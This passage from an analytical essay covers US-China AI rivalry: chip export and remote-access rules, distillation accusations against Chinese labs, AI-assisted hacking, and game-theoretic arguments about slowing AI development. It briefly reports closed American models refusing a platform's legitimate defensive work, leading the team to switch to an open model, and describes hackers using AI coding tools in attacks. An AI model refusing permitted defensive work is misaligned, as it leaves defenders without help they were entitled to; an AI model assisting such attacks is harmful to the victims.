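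Bessent's explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s has to let an American agency see a list of its customers, and the chip it gets is a generation old. It also can't be sure that Washington will license the spare parts or the next order. Until November, it could rent better chips in Southeast Asia. If orders pick up now that renting is harder, the ability to rent was probably an important reason for not buying.

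The laboratory test is a working assurance standard of the kind that the two countries lack for AI models. The exporter makes a precise claim about the chip, and a tester with no financial interest in the sale checks that claim on samples the tester chose. But Washington could set this up quickly because it didn't need Beijing's agreement. Chinese buyers have no say in who tests the chips, and the laboratory must not be under Chinese control.

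### Renting chips abroad

The older rules mostly governed where a chip went and who owned it. They did much less to stop a Chinese company from using chips in Malaysia over the internet. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, also sold computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

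On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close this gap. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it through a subsidiary in Singapore.

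"Significant" means a total TPP of more than 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a single system, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. In H200s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

This threshold is low for a company that wants to train a frontier model. Washington had cleared each of the Chinese buyers in May to own about 100 times as many H200s in China.

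The rule also covers operators that take on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Those already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect on 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so the matter may end up in court.

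The table applies the January and November rules to some typical cases.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Licence | How officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| Buy H200s for use in China | Needed | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| Buy Blackwell chips for use in China | Needed | Presumption of denial |
| Buy H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia | Needed | Presumption of denial |
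| Rent 500 H200s from a Malaysian operator with no other Chinese customers | Not needed for the rental | No decision |
| Rent 5,000 H200s from the same operator | Needed | Case by case |
| Run an online shop's recommendations on rented chips | Exempt from the rental rule | No decision |

Apart from its effect on rentals, the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which it must do monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Microsoft can therefore get chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian owner can.

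The rule also gives chip designers in the affected countries fewer ways to show that a chip made for them at an advanced foreign factory is not a restricted AI chip. BIS warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, so Washington is prepared to use trade penalties to enforce its chip controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the latest restriction on Beijing's access to AI chips as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury also leads the AI talks with Beijing.

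The Megaspeed case helps explain the quarrel between the departments. In the week before the rule came out, Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump then suggested that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce and the Justice Department answered that their investigation had begun in 2024. If Trump is right, diplomacy influenced chip enforcement before anyone formally proposed linking the two.

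### Whether to trade chips for safety

Washington keeps chips out of the AI talks, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommended. This should help avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks, and it lets each side take part without giving up its position. Beijing, for example, can discuss how to stop a model escaping from a sandbox without accepting that the chip controls are fair.

Many American officials also regard the controls as a safety measure in themselves. BIS justifies the November rule partly on the grounds that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage. Bessent said on 20 November that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, giving China better chips in return for a safety promise would increase the danger the promise was meant to reduce.

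That argument is weaker for accidents than for attacks. A Chinese laboratory with too little computing power may cut safety tests before it cuts training, and an escaped model could do damage in both countries. But nobody has shown that Chinese laboratories would use extra chips for testing.

Sebastian Mallaby's proposal to loosen the chip controls in return for a safety pact would matter most if exchanging information is not enough. Asking Beijing to delay a powerful model, or to let outsiders test it, is asking for a major concession, and Washington may have to offer something in return. Chips are among the few things the US has that China wants and can't yet make as well.

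However, permission to buy more H200s is worth little to China, which is buying hardly any of those it can already get. Washington would have to offer Blackwell chips or the machines for making advanced chips, and political resistance to exporting either is much stronger. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for AI chips. Beijing could not be sure that Congress would let Trump keep his side of a deal.

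Selling chips would also be a largely permanent concession, while Beijing could break its safety promise at any time. If it did so a year after the chips arrived, Washington could stop further shipments but could not get back the chips already in Chinese data centres.

Rented chips would solve part of this problem. An operator in Malaysia can cut off a customer within minutes, and BIS reviews applications for large rentals case by case. BIS could license a rental on the condition that the customer submit any frontier model trained on the chips to agreed tests before release. If the customer refused, the operator would end the service. The Chinese company could use better chips than it can buy, and Washington would get test results without any chips going to China.

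Neither government has proposed such a deal, and Beijing would have good reasons to dislike it. An American agency would in effect be regulating Chinese models, and a company that depended on rented chips could lose them in an unrelated trade dispute, such as one over soybeans. Washington might also learn a good deal about Chinese progress from the test reports. Still, the deal would be a smaller and safer experiment than selling Blackwell chips in exchange for a general promise, especially if the first licence covered one company and one model.

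Beijing argues that the restrictions damage the trust that cooperation needs. A week before the new chip rule, Ma reported in the state newspaper Global Times that Chinese experts wanted Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. The American case for separation depends on the controls being about security and not for sale. Washington has weakened that case by taking 25% of the revenue from H200 sales, because the payment does not make the chips any less dangerous to sell.

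Chinese officials object to American leverage, but China uses its minerals in much the same way. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, and ten days later China announced its wider rare-earth controls. The truce suspended both. Export controls have been part of the trade bargain since Busan, even though Washington keeps them out of the AI talks.

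### What happened in November

The chip rule came out on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, and took legal effect on the 19th, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. The timing was very poor if Washington wanted to win Beijing's trust. If the controls made cooperation impossible, Xi might have cancelled the meeting or dropped AI from the agenda.

At the presidential level, the two countries kept AI safety separate from their trade disputes. Xi received Trump warmly and called for closer coordination on AI's security risks. In an interview the next day, Bessent defended the chip restrictions and praised the understanding on military AI. He said competition over AI would not affect that understanding.

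It was a fairly easy test, though. Xi was hosting the APEC summit, and a public quarrel would have spoiled it. He also had tariff cuts to finalise and another meeting with Trump coming in Miami. Agreeing that humans should control AI required no concession from him, so it doesn't show that Beijing would do detailed technical work under the same conditions. If the formal AI exchange due in November did not take place, the chip rule may have been one reason, but neither government has said so.

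The sequence also gives little support to the case for trading chips. Washington imposed the rule without asking for anything in return, so nobody knows what Beijing would have offered for a delay. Trump could have postponed publication by a month and asked for a named Chinese technical team and a date for its first meeting. That request would have been proportionate to the delay, but the exchange would also have taught Beijing that American security rules are negotiable, which supporters of separation want to avoid.

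The rule had not yet had much effect on Chinese companies when the presidents met, because operators already serving them had three months to apply for licences. The truce is due to run out on 10 January, and the operators' deadline follows on 17 February. If BIS refuses most of the applications, Chinese laboratories could lose computing power they now use, and Xi would have a much stronger reason to withdraw his negotiators.

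## Rivalry and mistrust: the case for and against talking

If the new chip rule costs Chinese laboratories much of their computing power, people in Beijing who distrust the AI talks will have a better argument for leaving them. Sceptics in Washington object that Chinese companies build their models by copying American ones, and that Chinese hackers use AI to break into other countries' computers. Each government tends to see the other's AI as a threat that its own AI helps defend against.

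### Copying answers from American models

The first American complaint is about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But a company can also send a rival's model many hard questions, keep the best answers and train its own model on them.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and turned the result into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. This method, called distillation, transfers selected skills, not the whole model, and the student model still needs computing power. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI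 and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

The recent accusations concern much larger operations. The table draws on Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), CyberScoop, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) and Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

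| Accuser (2026) | Accused | Alleged scale | Grounds given in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts | Matching network addresses, account data and timing, described but not published |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks | Dates and totals |
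| NSA, FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency, September | The same four, plus StepFun and Z.ai | Millions of exchanges by Moonshot alone | Which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests |
| OpenAI, September | People working for Moonshot | A "core cluster" of activity that involved 15,000 suspicious users by late July | None for the link to Moonshot |

A single account in such an operation can look fairly ordinary. Uren (2026) dates the Alibaba campaign from 22 April to 5 June, so the average account sent about 26 messages a day over those 45 days. A busy programmer could send as many. Companies therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and operated in sync, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

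Outsiders can't check most of these claims because the companies making them hold the logs. Those companies also compete with the firms they accuse. But Chinese researchers have written in their own papers that they used American models' answers, so there is little doubt that distillation happens. It is much less certain how much Chinese progress depends on it. The three US agencies called it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

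*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but has not done so. One of the report's sources says this is partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, which suggests that distillation matters. Yet on 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of the size and claims matches much larger ones. The company can apparently still make progress without new answers from American models, though GLM-5.4 may have benefited from older ones.

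### What Beijing says about copying

China's Ministry of Commerce first replied in July, after the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's work to build Kimi K3. According to the introduction to an English translation of the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. These two claims are somewhat inconsistent.

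By September the ministry was relying mostly on the second. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese firms, but also offered "constructive and professional discussions".

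US Commerce Department officials had already raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reported. The Chinese officials defended the technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. Washington could test whether they would act by giving Beijing the evidence on one company, though this would also show Chinese developers how American companies detect distillation.

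The US agencies were cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". AsiaOne reports that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry but do not tell companies to distil American models.

The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, which could interfere with shared testing. A Chinese laboratory that sends an American model thousands of similar test questions would look a lot like a distiller, and it might publish scores based on answers the company had deliberately made worse. The agencies would have companies inform legitimate researchers, but somebody would have to decide which Chinese laboratories count as legitimate.

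### Hacking with both countries' models

The second American complaint is about cyberattacks. In August, Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-linked Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and writing malicious software. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since the groups may also have hired more people or received new orders.

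In June, the security company Hunt.io found more direct evidence on 13 servers in Hong Kong, which held stolen source code, attack programs and the hackers' own logs. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), the hackers used DeepSeek V4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Code to rework attacks and produce fake web pages. They got into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and attacked companies in Taiwan. SC Media calls them "Chinese actors", which doesn't necessarily mean they worked for the state.

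The hackers used an American model as well as a Chinese one, so a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted over eight months. Anthropic can close an account once it discovers misuse, but nobody can switch off a copy of DeepSeek's model on a hacker's own server.

Beijing has long denied hacking other countries and accuses the United States of doing so. It could also point to the July attack on Hugging Face by American AI agents. Clement Delangue, the platform's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team then used an open Chinese model, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

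In *Dark models* (2026), Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. If so, officials will more often have to guess who is behind an attack, and they will probably suspect the rival government first.

### The "AI Iron Curtain"

Beijing's main complaint is that Washington wants to keep China behind. Citing national security, Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI also restricts access there. Chinese defenders can't use Mythos, and the US government limits the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy or rent.

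In June the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain". It accused "some people" in the United States of a "zero-sum mentality" and of turning AI into a weapon by limiting investment, chips and cloud computing (Tian, 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). But it also called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with Washington, so the commentary was partly an argument for the talks.

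Chinese scholars connect the two countries' complaints. Fudan University published an analysis attributing the distillation charges to American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. The timing lends this some support, since the White House accused Moonshot within days of the release of Kimi K3. The ban on sales also explains some of the fake accounts, because a Chinese company can't open a real one. It doesn't explain all of them, as the terms of service forbid even paying customers to train a competing model on Claude's answers without permission.

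China has responded partly by starting its own organisation. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia but no major Western democracy. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

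The agreement's stated aim is "beneficial, safe and fair" AI, the phrase the Chinese delegation used in Geneva. For some members, "fair" clearly includes access to the technology. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

WAICO has founding members and a host city, but governments usually have to ratify such an agreement after signing it, and it isn't clear how many have done so or whether the agreement is in force. WAICO also hasn't published a testing method comparable to the guidance from NAAIMES, the network of government testing institutes that includes the United States but not China. If each body later writes its own tests, a company in Indonesia or Kenya might have to choose between them.

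### Why neither country wants to slow down first

Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins". Amodei, who called in September for AI companies to slow down, said that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (quoted in ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). A simple two-player game helps illustrate their disagreement.

Suppose each country can either slow its AI development or race. A country that races alone gains a lead, and the other loses as much as the leader gains. If either country races, both suffer the same expected damage, because an accident with a dangerous model in one country could spread to the other. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and each pair gives the result for the United States first and China second.

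| | Lead worth 6, damage 4 | Lead worth 2, damage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| US slows, China races | −10, 2 | −6, −2 |
| US races, China slows | 2, −10 | −2, −6 |
| Both race | −4, −4 | −4, −4 |

When the lead is worth 6, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. Racing gives the United States 2 instead of 0 if China slows, and −4 instead of −10 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and end up with −4, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Friendly talks don't solve it, because each side would race even if it were certain that the other would slow.

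When the lead is worth only 2, each country should slow if the other does, since 0 is better than −2, and race if the other races, since −4 is better than −6. Each then has to judge how likely the other is to slow. If *p* is that probability, slowing is the better choice when:

*p* × damage > lead.

With these numbers, *p* has to be above 50%, so anything that gives each government good reason to expect restraint from the other, such as inspections or a record of kept promises, can change what both do. If a lead were worth 6, *p* would have to be above 150%, which is impossible.

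Trump and Amodei disagree mainly about the size of two numbers that nobody can measure. Someone who expects the leader in AI to gain lasting military superiority will use the first column, and someone who thinks a runaway model could do enormous damage will use the second.

The game leaves out a lot. It treats each choice as final, but a country that slowed down for three months could start again if it saw the other racing, so it would risk much less than the table suggests. It also treats the two countries as equals, but China is behind and might see a joint slowdown as a way to keep it behind.

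American officials' claims about distillation also weaken the case for racing. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September, as quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). If he is right, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy when American ones slowed down, so they could catch up during an American pause but would struggle to overtake. People who think Chinese companies are making most of their progress on their own have more reason to worry about a pause.

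Amodei proposes combining a slowdown with continued chip controls, so that the United States has a large enough lead to give up some of it for safety. The United States would then risk less by slowing down, but China would be agreeing to slow down while already short of chips. China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook".

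### How a shared enemy changes the game

Criminal misuse is an easier problem, because a country gives up much less by adding safeguards against criminals than by leaving the race. In a second illustrative game, each country decides whether to add safeguards that make its models less useful to criminals. Adding them reduces its payoff by 1. Criminals who use one country's unprotected models reduce each country's payoff by 2, so if neither country adds safeguards, each loses 4, as in the race.

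| | Criminals don't switch models | Criminals switch to the unprotected models |
|---|---|---|
| Both add safeguards | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Only the US does | −3, −2 | −5, −4 |
| Only China does | −2, −3 | −4, −5 |
| Neither does | −4, −4 | −4, −4 |

In the first column, each country should add safeguards whatever the other does, which requires no agreement and hardly any trust. The parallel action that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend works best in this situation.

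If criminals who can't use American models move to Chinese ones, safeguards in one country alone achieve nothing. Each government should then act only if it expects the other to act too. Open-weight models make switching easy, so the more criminals rely on them, the more the two governments need to know about each other's safeguards.

China has recently taken some steps without waiting for Washington. In October it proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). About a week later, Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights.

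The second step reduced the model's hacking ability only modestly. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot promised only not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If American models become better at hacking, Moonshot could release a more capable model without breaking this promise.

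### Politics in Washington

Trump's public remarks on AI risk have changed several times this year:

- **May:** after the Beijing summit, he told Fox News that "we want to have some guardrails".
- **14 September:** he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).
- **22 September:** he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.
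- **24 September:** he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.
- **Early November:** he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).
- **19 November:** he told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

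By November he was more or less back where he had been in May, though some of this looks like a change of mind between September and November. Throughout, he has objected to rules that might cause the United States to lose its lead. Unlike a promise to delay a model, a direct line to Beijing doesn't threaten that lead, which may be why Bessent could propose one in the same week that Trump attacked the "globalist scheme".

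David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has criticized both Chinese companies and American regulation. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, he said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block dangerous training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from smaller ones. His suspicion is reasonable, since extensive testing costs a start-up relatively more than it costs Anthropic, but this doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

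In July, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted a way to slow down, which neither country has yet, rather than an immediate halt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council in September that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which suggests that companies have more choice than talk of a race implies.

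Congress will strongly influence what American negotiators can offer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast a model's abilities grow. Most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

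Until a law like this passes, Trump can't easily promise Xi that American companies will delay a model, because he has no general power to make them. He could use export controls, as his administration did against Anthropic in June, but those restrict who may use a model abroad, not what the company does with it at home. Beijing would therefore have good reason to doubt an American promise to slow down.

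### Politics in Beijing

Xi doesn't face a hostile Congress, but his goals conflict. He said at the White House in September that AI must always remain "under human control", and promised at the Shanghai conference in July to balance development with security through laws, standards and ethical guidelines. But he also wants factories to adopt AI quickly and Chinese models to spread around the world.

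The strategy has worked well so far. China's best models were once as much as five years behind American ones and now trail by only a few months, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Some American companies now use Chinese models because they are cheaper. Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models of its own to compete. The White House has also defended open models while accusing Chinese companies of theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), so neither government is likely to propose a general ban on them.

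However, publishing a model's weights means giving up control of it. If Z.ai later discovers that GLM-5.3 can do something dangerous, it can fix its own online service but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Xi's phrase may therefore apply better to weapons and Chinese chatbots than to the models China exports. The draft export controls suggest that some officials have noticed the problem, but it isn't clear whether the controls would cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

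This also affects which limits Beijing could accept. A waiting period before publishing weights would mostly affect Chinese companies, since the leading American ones keep theirs private. A limit on very large training runs would probably hurt American companies more, because they have more chips. Each government will prefer the limit that mainly restricts the other country's companies, so a fair agreement might have to include both limits.

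### Whether talking helps

Supporters of the talks often begin with what Washington could learn. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that dialogue "is how we get visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu asked whether Americans wanted to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

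This is a good argument for joining the talks, but it is also the best argument against them, because the other side can learn from them too. Chinese officials who read Chu's remarks will presumably say less, and they can use a meeting on testing to ask about American weaknesses. Kyle Chan suggests starting with exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, which would limit the damage to both sides but also remove most of the insight they could gain.

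The two countries would also learn different things from talking. American testers can already download most Chinese models, while China knows little about the strongest American ones, so Beijing would probably learn more from a frank discussion of models. The United States would gain more from learning how Beijing makes decisions, including who can order a laboratory to stop and whether companies must report accidents. It should therefore push for talks about procedures and emergencies before talks about what particular models can do.

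A second argument for talks is that they prevent misreadings. LaRoche worries that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack, and the leaders sometimes seem to misread each other even in peaceful circumstances. In September, Trump wrote that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was, hours before Xi called for keeping it under human control. Trump may have been claiming Chinese support for his own policy rather than misreading Xi. Either way, officials who had compared positions in detail could have told both leaders where they differed.

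The talks don't need to produce a treaty to be useful. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that formal agreement might be nearly impossible and that the leaders "just need to create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries". Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also wants more dialogue because he sees a growing need for cooperation. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (2026), Campbell thinks a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst dangers is possible.

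Many objections concern what the talks might lead to. R Street accepts crisis channels but fears that negotiations will drift towards enforceable limits, which would slow American companies. Trump expresses the same concern more bluntly when he warns that regulation helps China. Supporters of binding limits would reply that they want development to slow, provided that China slows too. The current dialogue is not binding, so this objection applies to a possible later stage.

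Delay can also mean that Washington postpones action against China to protect the talks. There is a little evidence for this. Trump suggested that the Commerce Department may have held back in the Megaspeed case to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October, five weeks after three agencies had named six companies over distillation, the government had not put any company on its export blacklist for it. But nobody has shown that diplomacy was the reason, and the talks did not prevent new restrictions, since the chip rule came out just before the Shenzhen summit.

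The objection that talks could create false comfort is harder to answer. Manoj Harjani of RSIS doubts that the two countries would use a warning mechanism effectively, and Beijing has left calls on earlier hotlines unanswered. If officials assume that China would call before an accident got out of control, they may spend less on their own monitoring. Members of Congress could also cite the dialogue as a reason not to pass a law.

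Neither government has relaxed much so far. Washington has kept testing Chinese models and tightened its chip controls, and Beijing has drafted new export controls. False comfort would become a bigger problem if the two governments opened the incident channel with a ceremony and then didn't use it.
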